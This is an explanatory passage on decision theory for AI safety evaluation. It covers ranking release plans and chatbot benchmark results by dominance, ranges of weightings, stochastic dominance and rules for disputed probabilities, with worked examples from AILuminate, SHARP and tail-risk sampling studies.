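With twelve independent hazards, dominance would rank only one pair in 2,048. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers twelve categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. Testers send a system 1,000 prompts in each category, and a panel of AI evaluators marks each response as acceptable or violating (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). The system's score is the percentage of all 12,000 responses that violate the standard.

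A system earns the grade "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its responses are violating. The other grades compare its share of violating responses with a reference share, taken from the two best-performing small open models. The system is "Very Good" if its share is at most half the reference, "Good" if it is less than 1.5 times the reference, "Fair" if it is less than three times, and "Poor" otherwise. Ghosh and colleagues intend the single grade to help nontechnical users with yes-or-no questions such as "Should I release this system?"

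Because every category has the same number of prompts and every violating response counts the same, the overall score is a weighted sum with equal weights. A system that gave eleven violating responses, all of them about indiscriminate weapons, would score 0.09% and still be "Excellent". If one system gives 20 violating responses about weapons and none elsewhere, and another gives none about weapons and three in each of the other eleven categories, the first has the better score, with 20 violations against 33. But the second system is safer if a violating response about weapons counts for more than 1.65 times as much as one in any other category.

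AILuminate also grades each hazard separately, so a user doesn't have to rely on the overall grade. The reference score differs from hazard to hazard, so "Good" on weapons and "Good" on defamation may stand for quite different shares of violating responses. The hazard grades still suit dominance well, because dominance compares systems only within a hazard. They might also separate systems that share an overall grade, such as the four graded "Very Good" in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which lists the results for version 1.0.

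### Why no release is always maximal

Dominance does not rank option N, no release, against any of the four plans, and different scores would hardly change that. N scores zero on every hazard, so a plan that adds even a tenth of a point of harm on one of them cannot dominate it, however large the plan's benefit. N also cannot dominate a plan that has any benefit. Dominance can therefore rank one release plan above another, but it cannot rank a plan with both some harm and some benefit above or below no release.

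This rules out deciding releases by dominance alone. A regulator that allowed only releases that dominate N would block every system with any risk, while one that blocked only releases that N dominates would allow every system with some benefit.

Withholding a system may also be dangerous. For instance, defenders might have used it to find flaws in their software, in which case N should have a cyber score above zero. Suppose that score is 4. Plan B, at 3, is now safer than N on cyber misuse, but N is still safer on biological misuse and loss of control, so N remains maximal. N would stop being maximal only if some plan were at least as safe on every hazard. Otherwise, anyone who argues for release has to say, at least roughly, how much harm the benefit is worth.

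### Ranking by every admissible weighting

A committee that can't agree on one weighting may still be able to rank some options if it agrees on a set of reasonable weightings, called the admissible weightings. It can rank X above Y if X's total harm is no higher than Y's under every admissible weighting and lower under at least one. If only one weighting is admissible, this rule gives the complete ordering of the weighted sum. If every positive weighting is admissible, it gives dominance, because a large enough weight on any hazard where X is worse than Y makes X's total higher. Sets in between usually rank more pairs than dominance and fewer than a single weighting.

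To compare two plans over a range of weightings, the committee only has to check the two ends of the range. Let r be the biological weight divided by the cyber weight, and set the cyber weight to 1. Plan A's total harm minus plan B's is then 3 − 2r, since loss of control cancels out. This difference is a straight line in r, so if plan A does less harm at both ends of a range, it does less harm everywhere in between.

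The same holds with more hazards. If the biological weight can run from 1 to 3 and the weight on loss of control from 0.5 to 4, the admissible weightings form a rectangle. Every point in the rectangle is an average of its four corners, and the difference in harm between two plans at that point is the same average of the differences at the corners. If X is safer at all four corners, it is safer throughout. Twelve hazards with one weight fixed would give 2,048 corners, but a single check is enough. To test whether X is always safer than Y, the committee sets each weight to its upper limit where X is the more harmful plan and to its lower limit where X is the less harmful one. If X still has the lower total, no other admissible weighting can reverse the result. (This shortcut relies on adding up weighted scores, and it can fail if the committee combines the scores in some other way.)

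The weighted sums showed that A is safer than B when r is above 1.5. B is safer than D when r is below 2, because B has two more points of biological harm and four fewer points of cyber harm.

| Admissible range for r | A and B | B and D | Maximal release plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | A above B | D above B | A |
| 1 to 1.9 | Unranked | B above D | A and B |
| 1 to 3 | Unranked | Unranked | A and B |

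If r is at least 2, A is safer than B by at least one point, and D is level with B at exactly 2 and safer above it. Every pair then has a ranking, and A is the optimal release plan whatever the exact value of r. If r ranges from 1 to 1.9, A and B are unranked, because B is safer at 1 (10 against 11) and A is safer at 1.9 (12.8 against 13.6). B is safer than D at both ends of that range (10 against 12, and 13.6 against 13.8). If the upper limit is 3 instead, B and D are also unranked, because D is safer at 3 (16 against 18). Dominance could not rank C and D, but D is safer in all three ranges because C's advantage of one cyber point is too small to make up for three more points of biological harm and one more of loss of control.

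A committee can find its range by asking its members which exchanges they would accept. If everyone would accept one more point of cyber harm to remove one point of biological harm, r is at least 1. If no one would accept more than three, r is at most 3. Alternatively, each member could name a ratio, and the range could run from the lowest to the highest. Because the difference in weighted harm between two options is linear in r, one option ranks above another across that whole range exactly when every member ranks it higher.

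Ranges can also settle whether to release at all, which dominance can't do. If r runs from 1 to 3 and the weights on cyber misuse and loss of control are both 1, A's total harm is between 11 and 15, and B's is between 10 and 18. Each plan has 5 points of benefit. If the committee agrees that a point of benefit is worth at least 4 points of cyber harm, the benefit is worth at least 20, so A and B both rank above N under every admissible weighting. If a point of benefit is worth at most 1.5, the benefit is worth at most 7.5, so N ranks above both. In the first case the committee has a firm reason to release something, even though A and B are still unranked against each other.

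### The theorems behind sets of weightings

A series of theorems shows that partial orderings in general have a structure similar to ranking by unanimity among weightings. The theorems concern utility functions, which assign higher numbers to better outcomes. Most of them concern gambles, which a utility function compares by the average utility they can be expected to yield.

In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann dropped completeness from the standard axioms for preferences between gambles. He showed that for anyone who satisfies the remaining axioms, there is at least one utility function on which, whenever they prefer one gamble to another, the preferred one has the higher expected utility. But the function also ranks the pairs that the person leaves unranked, so we can't tell from it which pairs those are.

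Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 with a set of utility functions. They assumed that preferences are transitive and also continuous, meaning that a ranking that holds along a converging sequence of gambles also holds at the limit. They also assumed independence, which means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change how the two compare. Under these assumptions, a person's preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions. The person ranks gamble p at least as high as gamble q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every function in the set. If p has higher expected utility under some functions and lower under others, the person does not rank the two gambles.

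In 2011, Özgür Evren and Ok studied the same kind of representation for options that need not be gambles, and found conditions under which all the functions can be continuous. Aryal's *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (2025) shows that when there are finitely many options, a finite list of linear inequalities describes all the utility functions that fit a partial ordering. Linear programming, a standard computing method, can therefore be used to find the highest or lowest value of a linear formula over those functions.

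For the release plans, dominance on harm needs only three functions, one for each hazard. The ordering with r between 1 and 1.9 needs only two, the weighted sums at r = 1 and r = 1.9. The theorems also allow functions that aren't weighted sums. For example, a committee member who thinks a score of 8 is far more than twice as bad as a score of 4 has a curved function, which fits the theorems but not the formula for H(X). The theorems don't determine which functions a committee should admit. But they do show that someone who leaves pairs unranked can satisfy every standard axiom except completeness, so leaving pairs unranked isn't necessarily a sign of loose reasoning.

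Recent work uses these sets to describe disagreement within a group. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) considers the condition that a committee or society should leave two gambles unranked if none of its members can rank them. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, apply the idea to judgements about how well off a whole society is. They have in mind problems such as pandemic response and global environmental policy, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

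They require the ranking to be continuous and to meet three further conditions. It must rank a change as an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses, it must favour transfers from better-off to worse-off people, and it must not depend on people whom the choice does not affect. They show that a ranking that meets these conditions corresponds to a set of evaluation functions. Each function converts every person's wellbeing into a value and adds up the values. The value rises with wellbeing, but by less for people who are already well off. The more sharply these increases shrink, the more the function penalises inequality.

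Suppose the set contains two functions, one that adds up two people's wellbeing and one that adds up the square roots of their wellbeing. The distribution (4, 4) has a lower sum than (1, 8) (8 versus 9), but a higher sum of square roots (4 versus about 3.8). The pair is unranked because which distribution is better depends on how much inequality matters. But (5, 5) is better than (1, 8) on both functions, so people who disagree about inequality can still agree that it is better.

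### Using partly numerical information

Sometimes a committee knows more than the order of the scores but less than it would need for a weighted sum. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022), in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, show how to use such information. They let some criteria have scores whose differences are meaningful, so that an improvement of three points is larger than an improvement of one, while other criteria have only an order. Likewise, a committee may know which scenario is more likely without knowing any probability exactly. (The section on uncertain probabilities takes up cases where even that is in dispute.)

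Suppose plan X has a cyber harm of 2 if attackers are slow to adopt the model and 6 if they are quick, while plan Y has a cyber harm of 5 in both scenarios. The plans are otherwise the same, and slow adoption is at least as likely as quick adoption. Comparing the plans scenario by scenario doesn't rank them, because X is better in one and worse in the other. But X is three points better under slow adoption, the scenario at least as likely, and only one point worse under quick adoption, so X has the lower expected harm. This conclusion doesn't depend on exactly how likely slow adoption is, or on how much worse three points are than one. It would not follow if the scores only ranked harms by severity.

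Jansen and colleagues generalise this by comparing exchanges of one outcome for another. One exchange counts as at least as large an improvement as another if it gains at least as much on every numerical criterion and, on each criterion that only ranks outcomes, starts at least as low and ends at least as high. They allow every utility function consistent with these comparisons and with the order of the outcomes themselves. One option ranks at least as high as another if its expected utility is at least as high for every allowed utility function and every allowed set of probabilities. Again, only the extreme sets of probabilities need checking, each with a linear program. If the committee knows only how five scenarios rank in likelihood, there are five extreme sets: all the probability on the likeliest scenario, an even split between the two likeliest, and so on up to an even split between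 all five.

They illustrate the method with invented data on six algorithms in five scenarios. Running time and performance have numerical scores, while explainability is only ranked. Requiring dominance in every scenario rejects none of the algorithms, while the new ordering rejects three. It can reject more if the user sets a threshold, which is the minimum difference in utility between any better outcome and a worse one. A medium threshold leaves two algorithms, and the highest possible threshold leaves one. The first three rejections follow from information the user already had. The others depend on the threshold, which excludes utility functions that give some improvements almost no value. The user needs a separate reason to exclude those functions.

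This kind of information doesn't settle the comparison between plans A and B. If their scores are certain, no exchange on biological harm counts as larger or smaller than one on cyber harm, so the plans stay unranked without a threshold.

### Are the edges of the range arbitrary?

A critic can object that the endpoints of a range are as hard to justify as a single ratio. If nobody can justify choosing a ratio of 1.6 rather than 1.4, nobody can justify ending a range at 1.9 rather than 2.1 either. The choice of endpoint can also change the result, since plan B ranks above D if the range runs from 1 to 1.9, but the two are unranked if it runs from 1 to 2.1.

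This is a fair objection to trusting a ranking that depends on exactly where the range ends. But widening a range is less disruptive than changing a single weighting. A committee that changes its one ratio from 1.4 to 1.6 reverses its ranking from B over A to A over B. If a committee widens a range, a ranked pair may become unranked, but it cannot reverse. Similarly, two committees whose ranges overlap by more than a single point may disagree about whether a pair can be ranked, but they cannot rank it in opposite ways, because the weightings they share would have to favour both plans at once.

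The exact edges of the range often make no difference. A is above C and D whatever the range, and A and B are unranked on any range that extends to both sides of 1.5, whether it runs from 1 to 1.9 or from 0.5 to 10. The scores on HELM AIR are a more realistic test. Dominance leaves five of the 28 pairs of models unranked. If people agree only that no risk category should count for more than twice as much as any other, all 28 pairs can be ranked, with GPT-5 first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet second. Any limit up to about 2.4 gives the same ranking. Even if one category could count for ten times as much as another, 25 of the pairs would be ranked, though GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet would be unranked again.

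Bruggemann and Carlsen tested their pesticide ranking in a similar way. They started from two weightings, one with equal weights and one that gave accumulation 60% of the weight, and drew random weightings from a narrower and a wider band around each. With equal starting weights, each criterion's weight could range from about 27% to 47% in the narrower band and from 20% to 60% in the wider one. DDT and chlordane were among the most hazardous in all four cases, and five other pesticides always ranked in the same order. The remaining five changed places depending on the starting weights and the width of the band. A regulator could act on the stable part of that ranking without deciding where the bands should end.

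A committee can start by calculating the ratio at which each comparison reverses, rather than by choosing the limits of a range, and then ask whether the true ratio could reasonably lie on the other side. For B and D that ratio is 2. If the members are confident that biological harm should count for less than 1.5 times as much as cyber harm, they can rank B above both A and D. If they would set the upper limit at 1.9 rather than 2.1 but can't explain why, they can leave B and D unranked without affecting the choice of the best option, since A ranks above D anyway.

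## How can risks be compared when probabilities are uncertain?

The harm scores so far have been single numbers, but two systems with the same cyber score of 6 could carry very different risks. One might cause moderate damage every year, while the other causes none in most years and a disaster once a century. To distinguish them, a committee needs a distribution of harm for each system, which lists the losses it could cause and the probability of each. Suppose for now that all losses are measured in the same unit, so the committee does not have to weigh biological harm against cyber harm.

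### Two ways to rank distributions

First-order stochastic dominance ranks system X as safer than system Y if, whatever size of loss we pick, X is no more likely than Y to exceed it, and for at least one size X is less likely to. Writing L(X) for X's loss, the condition is:

Pr(L(X) > t) ≤ Pr(L(Y) > t) for every t, with < for at least one t

Everyone who prefers smaller losses to larger ones can accept this ranking, whether they like gambling or hate it.

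Second-order stochastic dominance compares the expected amount by which the loss exceeds each threshold:

E[max(L(X) − t, 0)] ≤ E[max(L(Y) − t, 0)] for every t, with < for at least one t

One partial order ranks X as no riskier than Y if X's average loss is no higher than Y's in the worst 1% of cases, the worst 10%, and every other share up to 100%, where the average is the ordinary expected loss. Among people who prefer smaller losses, all those who are also risk-averse would agree with this ranking. Risk-averse here means that each extra unit of loss is at least as bad for them as the one before.

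For example, first-order dominance doesn't rank a certain loss of 5 against an even chance of losing 0 or 10, because the certain loss is more likely to exceed 4 and the gamble is more likely to exceed 6. Second-order dominance ranks the certain loss as safer. No risk-averse person would prefer the gamble, though someone who enjoys risk might.

The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz gave the classic account of this ordering in 1970. They showed that three definitions of "riskier" are equivalent for distributions with the same expected value. The riskier prospect is the safer one plus random noise that averages zero, it has more of its probability in the tails, and no risk-averse person prefers it. (The gamble above is the certain loss plus noise of 5 in either direction.) Many pairs with the same expected value still have no ranking, because risk-averse people disagree about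 them.

Standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, would rank every pair of systems, but it can contradict both orders. Suppose a committee scores each system by its expected loss plus one standard deviation. A system that always causes a loss of 10 scores 10. A system that causes a loss of 10 with probability 0.99, and otherwise no loss, scores about 10.9, so the committee would rate it more dangerous even though its loss is never larger.

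### A pair that neither order ranks

System P causes a loss of 1 with probability 0.0999 and a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.0001. System Q causes a loss of 3 with probability 0.10. Each system otherwise causes no loss.

| Measure | P | Q | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 10% | 10% | Level |
| Expected loss | 0.20 | 0.30 | P |
| Chance of a loss above 2 | 0.01% | 10% | P |
| Chance of a loss above 3 | 0.01% | 0 | Q |
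| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 2.998 | 3 | P, barely |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of cases | 10.99 | 3 | Q |

P has the lower expected loss but the worse tail, so neither order ranks the two systems. Risk-averse people can reasonably disagree about which is safer. Suppose a loss of 3 is three times as bad as a loss of 1. Then Q is safer for anyone who thinks a loss of 1,000 is more than 2,001 times as bad as a loss of 1. A committee that looked only at the worst 5% of cases would find the systems almost level, but it would strongly favour Q if it looked only at the worst 1%.

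Making P's catastrophe rarer would not be enough to rank P as safer, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe would leave P more likely than Q to cause a loss above 3. In general, neither order can rank a system as safer if it is more likely than the other to cause the largest loss that either could cause. But if the catastrophe's probability rises above about 1 in 5,000 while the overall chance of a loss stays at 10%, P's expected loss exceeds Q's and second-order dominance ranks Q as safer.

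Stochastic dominance favours caution about rare catastrophes. A worse tail can cause a system to rank below another, and it always prevents the system from ranking above, however well the system ordinarily performs. Both results depend on the probability of the worst outcome, which is usually the hardest to estimate.

### Completing the order with an index

Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano proposed a way to rank the remaining pairs. Aumann and Serrano (2008), in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, imagine a person with constant absolute risk aversion, whose attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much they already have. For each gamble, they find the degree of risk aversion at which this person would be indifferent between accepting and declining. The gamble's riskiness is the reciprocal of that number, so a gamble that only very bold people would accept has a high index. If g is the net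 gain from the gamble, the index R is the positive number that solves:

E[exp(−g/R)] = 1

The index applies only to gambles with a positive expected gain and some chance of a loss. P and Q only cause losses, so neither has an index. Suppose each also brings a guaranteed benefit of 1. Q then offers a gain of 1 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 2 with probability 0.1, and its index is about 1.07. P's index is about 288, so P is much riskier, and anyone with constant absolute risk aversion who would accept P would also accept Q.

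The main argument for the index is a "duality" axiom. As *Investment under Duality Risk Measure* (2014) states it, if one person is uniformly more risk-averse than another and accepts a gamble, the less averse person should accept any gamble that the index rates as less risky. Together with weak continuity and monotonicity conditions, this axiom determines the order of all gambles. A further axiom, that doubling a gamble's stakes doubles its riskiness, fixes the numbers up to a choice of unit. The index also agrees with both kinds of stochastic dominance wherever they rank two gambles, and it ranks the pairs they leave unranked.

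But the index completes the relation "riskier than", and a riskier gamble isn't always worse. A person who barely minds risk would accept both gambles and prefer P, since its expected gain is 0.80 and Q's is 0.70. The size of the benefit also matters. If it were 0.25 instead of 1, Q would have a negative expected gain and no risk-averse person would accept it, but someone who barely minds risk would still accept P. A committee that uses the index therefore has to know the probabilities and measure benefits and harms in the same unit.

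### When the probabilities are in dispute

Experts might put the chance of P's catastrophe anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The committee can compare the options under every probability distribution it considers reasonable. The economist Truman Bewley proposed in the 1980s that one option is better than another only if it is better under all of these distributions. This is the same unanimity test as ranking by every admissible weighting, with probabilities in place of weights.

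Suppose the committee compares options by expected loss. If q is the probability of the catastrophe and the overall chance of a loss stays at 10%, P's expected loss is 0.1 + 999q. If q lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, this is between 0.11 and 0.20, so P is better than Q under every distribution. If q could be as high as 1 in 1,000, P's expected loss could reach 1.10, and neither option ranks above the other.

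Bewley's rule compares options under each probability distribution separately, which is more informative than comparing their ranges of expected loss. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of P's catastrophe, whatever that chance is, and turn the prevented catastrophes into losses of 1. P's expected loss ranges from 0.11 to 1.10 without the safeguard and from about 0.105 to 0.60 with it. The ranges overlap, but the safeguarded version has a lower expected loss at every value of q, so Bewley's rule ranks it above the original. Experts whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of 100 can therefore still agree to add the safeguard.

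Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) compare Bewley's rule with its opposite, which Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied in 2011, in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*. Under the opposite rule, one option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well under *some* distribution in the set. This rule ranks every pair, including those Bewley's rule leaves unranked, but unlike Bewley's rule it is not transitive. For example, suppose a slightly worse version of Q causes a loss of 3.5 instead of 3. If q can be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the worse version is at least as good as P under some distribution, and P is at least as good as Q under another. Transitivity would then require the worse version to be at least as good as Q, but it is worse than Q under every distribution.

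Nakamura and Yanagita also study rules between these two, which they suggest could help a group combine the views of several experts. Suppose each expert has a range of probabilities. One test accepts "P is at least as good as Q" if at least one expert finds it true throughout their range. The other test accepts it if every expert finds it true somewhere in their range. For preferences that can be described by such tests, they prove three results:

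- Requiring every pair to have a ranking leads to accepting a statement when either test accepts it.
- Requiring a weak form of transitivity leads to accepting a statement only when both tests do. (The weak form says that comparisons with an uncertain option must never reverse the order of two certain outcomes.)
- Requiring both properties leads to averaging the advantages that the two tests measure.

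Suppose one expert puts q between 3 and 5 in 10,000, and another puts it between 1 and 5 in 100,000. The first is sure that Q has the lower expected loss, by at least 0.10, and the second is sure that P does, by at least 0.15. The statements "P is at least as good as Q" and "Q is at least as good as P" both pass the first test, but neither passes the second. A group that requires a statement to pass only one test would therefore treat the systems as tied, and a group that requires it to pass both would leave them unranked. Averaging gives P an advantage of (0.15 − 0.10)/2 = 0.025, so P ranks higher.

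The average avoids choosing a single probability, but it allows a large enough advantage claimed by one expert to compensate for the other expert's objection, just as a reduction in one hazard can compensate for an increase in another. It also doesn't guarantee full transitivity among uncertain options.

### Maximal options that are never the best

With three or more options, a set of probability distributions gives two different shortlists. Under Bewley's rule, an option is maximal if no other single option is better than it under every distribution in the set. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, called E-admissibility, which an option passes if it is at least as good as all the others under at least one distribution in the set.

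Suppose a committee can spend its safeguards budget on preventing biological misuse, cyber misuse or both. It doesn't know which kind attackers will favour, but it thinks the chance that they will favour biological misuse is between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Plan | Loss if attackers favour biology | Loss if attackers favour cyber | Expected loss at 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology first | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
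| Cyber first | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Split | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The split plan is maximal because it beats "biology first" at 0.3 and "cyber first" at 0.7. But it isn't E-admissible, because at every probability at least one of the other plans has an expected loss of 5 or less. If the split plan's loss were 4.5 instead of 6, it would be the best plan at 0.5 and would pass Levi's test. Every E-admissible option is maximal, so Levi's test can only shorten the list of maximal options.

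Levi's test removes the split plan because, whatever the right probability is, some other plan would have been better. But the committee doesn't know which one. A cautious committee might still want the split plan, because its expected loss is never above 6, while that of each other plan could reach 7.

A coin toss between the two specialised plans has an expected loss of 5 at every probability, which is always lower than the split plan's. If the coin toss counts as an option, the split plan is no longer maximal either. But after the toss, the committee has one of the specialised plans, whose expected loss could be 7. Whether Levi's test is too strict therefore depends on whether the committee should judge the toss before or after the coin lands.

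### Ranking language models by stochastic dominance

A group at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab began applying these orders to language models in 2023. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) criticised the "mean win rate", a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others. It does not measure how badly a model fails when it loses.

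One way to combine several metrics is to replace each response's score on each metric with its percentile among the pooled scores of all the models, then take a weighted geometric mean of the percentiles. This gives each response one number and each model a distribution of those numbers. The method compares whole distributions, but it still requires weights for the metrics. As with rescaling from best to worst, adding or removing a model can change how the others compare.

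Strict dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample, so Nitsure and colleagues measured how far each pair of models departs from it. Their "violation ratio" is 0 if the first model fully dominates the second and 1 if the second fully dominates the first. They then compared each model's average ratio against all the others, tested the differences for statistical significance, and combined the results into a single ranking. This ranking is close to a complete ordering, although they started from a partial one.

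How violations are measured matters a great deal for rare catastrophes. In the first-order version, Nitsure and colleagues squared the gaps between the two distributions, partly because this makes the analysis easier. Squaring magnifies the single huge loss, so Q almost dominates P, with a violation ratio of 0.004. An older version by Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy doesn't square the gaps, and on that measure P comes closer to dominating Q, with a ratio of 0.33. The relaxed test ranks a pair that strict dominance leaves unranked, but the ranking depends on a technical choice about how much large losses count.

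One experiment compared 12 instruction-following models on eight automatic metrics, using up to 5,000 test items. Flan-T5, an open model from Google, ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last under the dominance rankings. Second-order dominance rankings also changed less with sample size than mean win rate rankings did, and they matched ChatGPT's judgements of the same responses more closely.

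A second experiment measured toxic language in five open models. Each model completed about 20,000 prompts ten times, and an automated service scored the results on six metrics, including insults and threats. MosaicML's MPT 30b ranked least toxic, followed by Llama 2 7b, Llama 2 13b, Falcon 40b and Llama 2 70b. When the scoring included the prompt as well as the completion, Falcon rose from fourth to second. On non-toxic prompts alone, Llama 2 7b came first. These models are now old, but the changes in order show that a ranking of distributions depends on the prompts and the scoring method.

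Later work compares models without first merging the metrics. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) defines one model as dominating another if their results can be paired so that the first model's result is at least as good on every metric in every pair. This accounts for how the metrics vary together, such as whether a model's worst failures on two metrics occur in the same responses. The paper uses a relaxed version of dominance and combines the pairwise results into one ranking. On the same instruction data, this ranking agreed with ChatGPT's more closely than the rankings from merged metrics did.

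*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) keeps the ordering partial. It applies the method of comparing exchanges to benchmark results and reports which systems are maximal. This set is never larger than the one left by dominance on every metric and dataset, and it can be smaller. In the paper's invented example, two classifiers have the same running times, but one has accuracies of 0.75, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.96 on four datasets and the other has 0.99, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.75. Each is more accurate on two datasets, so comparing them dataset by dataset gives no ranking. But if the four datasets are equally likely, the second classifier is better, because its highest accuracy is greater (0.99 against 0.96) and its other three accuracies are the same as the first's when both sets are sorted.

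That comparison ignores which question each result came from. For harm, this is reasonable only if the scores already reflect how serious each failure is. Otherwise, a system that fails one question about nerve agents could look the same as one that fails one question about parking fines.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson's *SHARP* (2026), a benchmark of social harms, mainly measures a model's average risk on its worst 5% of prompts (the tail). Three AI judges scored 11 models' responses to 901 prompts for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability, and the benchmark combines the four scores with equal weight into one risk number. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher average risk than Claude 3.5 Sonnet over all prompts (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower one in the tail (3.50 against 3.78). This is the pattern of P and Q, and second-order dominance would leave the pair unranked. Abhishek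 and colleagues conclude that averages hide important differences in the tail, but the two measures put the other 54 pairs of models in the same order.

### How sampling error creates and hides rankings

Evaluators see only samples from the true distributions. If they run P and Q 1,000 times each, there is about a 90% chance that P's catastrophe never happens. P's observed losses would then all be 1 and Q's would all be 3, so second-order dominance would almost certainly rank P as safer. If the catastrophe happens even once, its observed frequency is at least ten times its true probability, and Q would almost certainly rank as safer. Second-order dominance does not rank the true distributions, but a test of this size would hardly ever show this. The evaluators would need about 30,000 runs of P for a 95% chance of seeing the catastrophe at least once.

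Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a similar problem in real models. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training, without trying to get around that training. When each model gave only its most predictable response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen with few samples, but less safe after about 1,000 responses per request. SHARP took one response per prompt, so its tail covers unusually difficult prompts but not unusually bad responses to ordinary ones.

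Running every test 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, they count that answer as one hundredth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of harm. They also found that harmless-looking changes in the wording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

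Sampling error can also hide a real difference. Abhishek and colleagues redrew their prompts at random 10,000 times to see how much the tail measure varied, and could tell apart only 80% of the pairs of models. They describe this as a partial ordering in tiers and suggest that users may treat models within a tier as interchangeable. But those models may still differ, and more prompts might show which is safer.

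Comparing more models makes real differences harder to confirm. Rioux and colleagues divide the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons to limit the chance of any false ranking. With 12 models there are 132 comparisons, counting each direction separately, so an overall error rate of 5% allows only about 0.04% for each. A pair that passes the test on its own may fail it when the benchmark includes ten other models, even though the data on that pair have not changed.

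Statistical tests also make assumptions about how the prompts were chosen. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) compared human writing with five methods of generating text with a language model, using 50 prompts, one automatic score and two sets of human ratings. It found significant evidence that none of the five methods dominates human writing. But the finding stays significant only if at most one of the 50 prompts comes from a different population than the rest. Safety evaluators should expect larger departures from random sampling, because attackers choose prompts to find failures that a random sample would miss.

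## Can a choice be justified if no option is best?

Ranges of weightings and probabilities can shorten the committee's list, but plans A and B may both still be on it when the deadline comes. If a rational choice must be at least as good as every alternative, the committee can't choose rationally, because neither plan meets that test. Sen argues that the test is too strict and that it is enough to choose a maximal option, one that no available option is better than.

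Sen starts from the fact that people often have to choose before they can rank every option. If Ashraf waits until he can rank the loss of Nineveh against the killing of a thousand people, both attacks go ahead. Saving either the city or the people is better than saving neither, so he has enough reason to save one. Sen adds that it would be acceptable, though not obligatory, for Ashraf to save the city and let the thousand people die. Many readers will disagree, but they are then ranking the two losses, and Sen's argument applies to pairs that remain unranked after careful reasoning.

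A maximal option also always exists if the list is finite and the ranking has no cycles. If we start with any option and keep moving to one that beats it, we can never return to an earlier option, so we must eventually reach one that nothing beats.

Sen illustrates the danger of holding out for the best option with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't decide between two haystacks. The stacks are usually taken to be equally good. Levi (2004), in *The Second Worst in Practical Conflict*, reads the story this way and points out that either stack would then be a best choice. Sen prefers a version in which the donkey can't tell which stack is better. It may then take the worse one, but eating from either is still better than starving. Sen thinks that advising the donkey to gather more information would evade the question of what it should do now.

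The donkey has to choose because waiting would kill it. A developer that waits a month loses a month of benefit but also avoids a month of harm, so waiting is more like option N, no release, which dominance does not rank against A or B. The donkey's case supports picking one of the two plans once the committee has decided to release something, but it doesn't show that the committee should release anything.

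### What exactly is justified

By Sen's argument, the committee can defend choosing release plan A or B, but not C or D. It is fully justified in rejecting C because A dominates it. Even someone who cares only about cyberattacks has no reason to prefer C to A. The case against D is just as strong.

The committee has much less to say for choosing A over B. It can say that B is not better, but it could have said the same about A if it had chosen B. Bradley (2015) argues similarly in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that people's preferences can explain why they didn't choose certain options, but usually not why they picked a particular one of the rest. To explain that, we have to look at other things, such as how they framed the choice or what convention they followed. If the committee picks A because the biosecurity team spoke last, it has not violated the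 ranking.

This justification may not satisfy the people whose cyber risk is higher under A. Suppose criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's network, and the hospital asks why the developer chose a plan with a cyber score of 6 when another plan scored 3. The committee can reply that B would have doubled the biological harm, from 2 to 4, and that it found no good reason to consider B an improvement. That is a real reason, since lowering the cyber risk would have put other people at greater risk, but it doesn't explain why the hospital should bear the risk instead of them. Under B, people exposed to a pathogen could have made the same complaint about biological risk. The hospital could reasonably ask for more, such as a say in the decision or help with its defences.

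The objection would be stronger if the committee had relied on dominance alone to release anything. If the only alternative is no release, even a plan that scores 9 on all three hazards and has a benefit of 0.1 is maximal under dominance, yet hardly anyone would call its release justified. More options can count as maximal when fewer comparisons are made, so a developer has an incentive to leave awkward comparisons unmade. Sen rules this out in principle by rejecting "valuational laziness" and asking people to rank whatever they can, but an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a committee has tried.

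### Levi's stricter test

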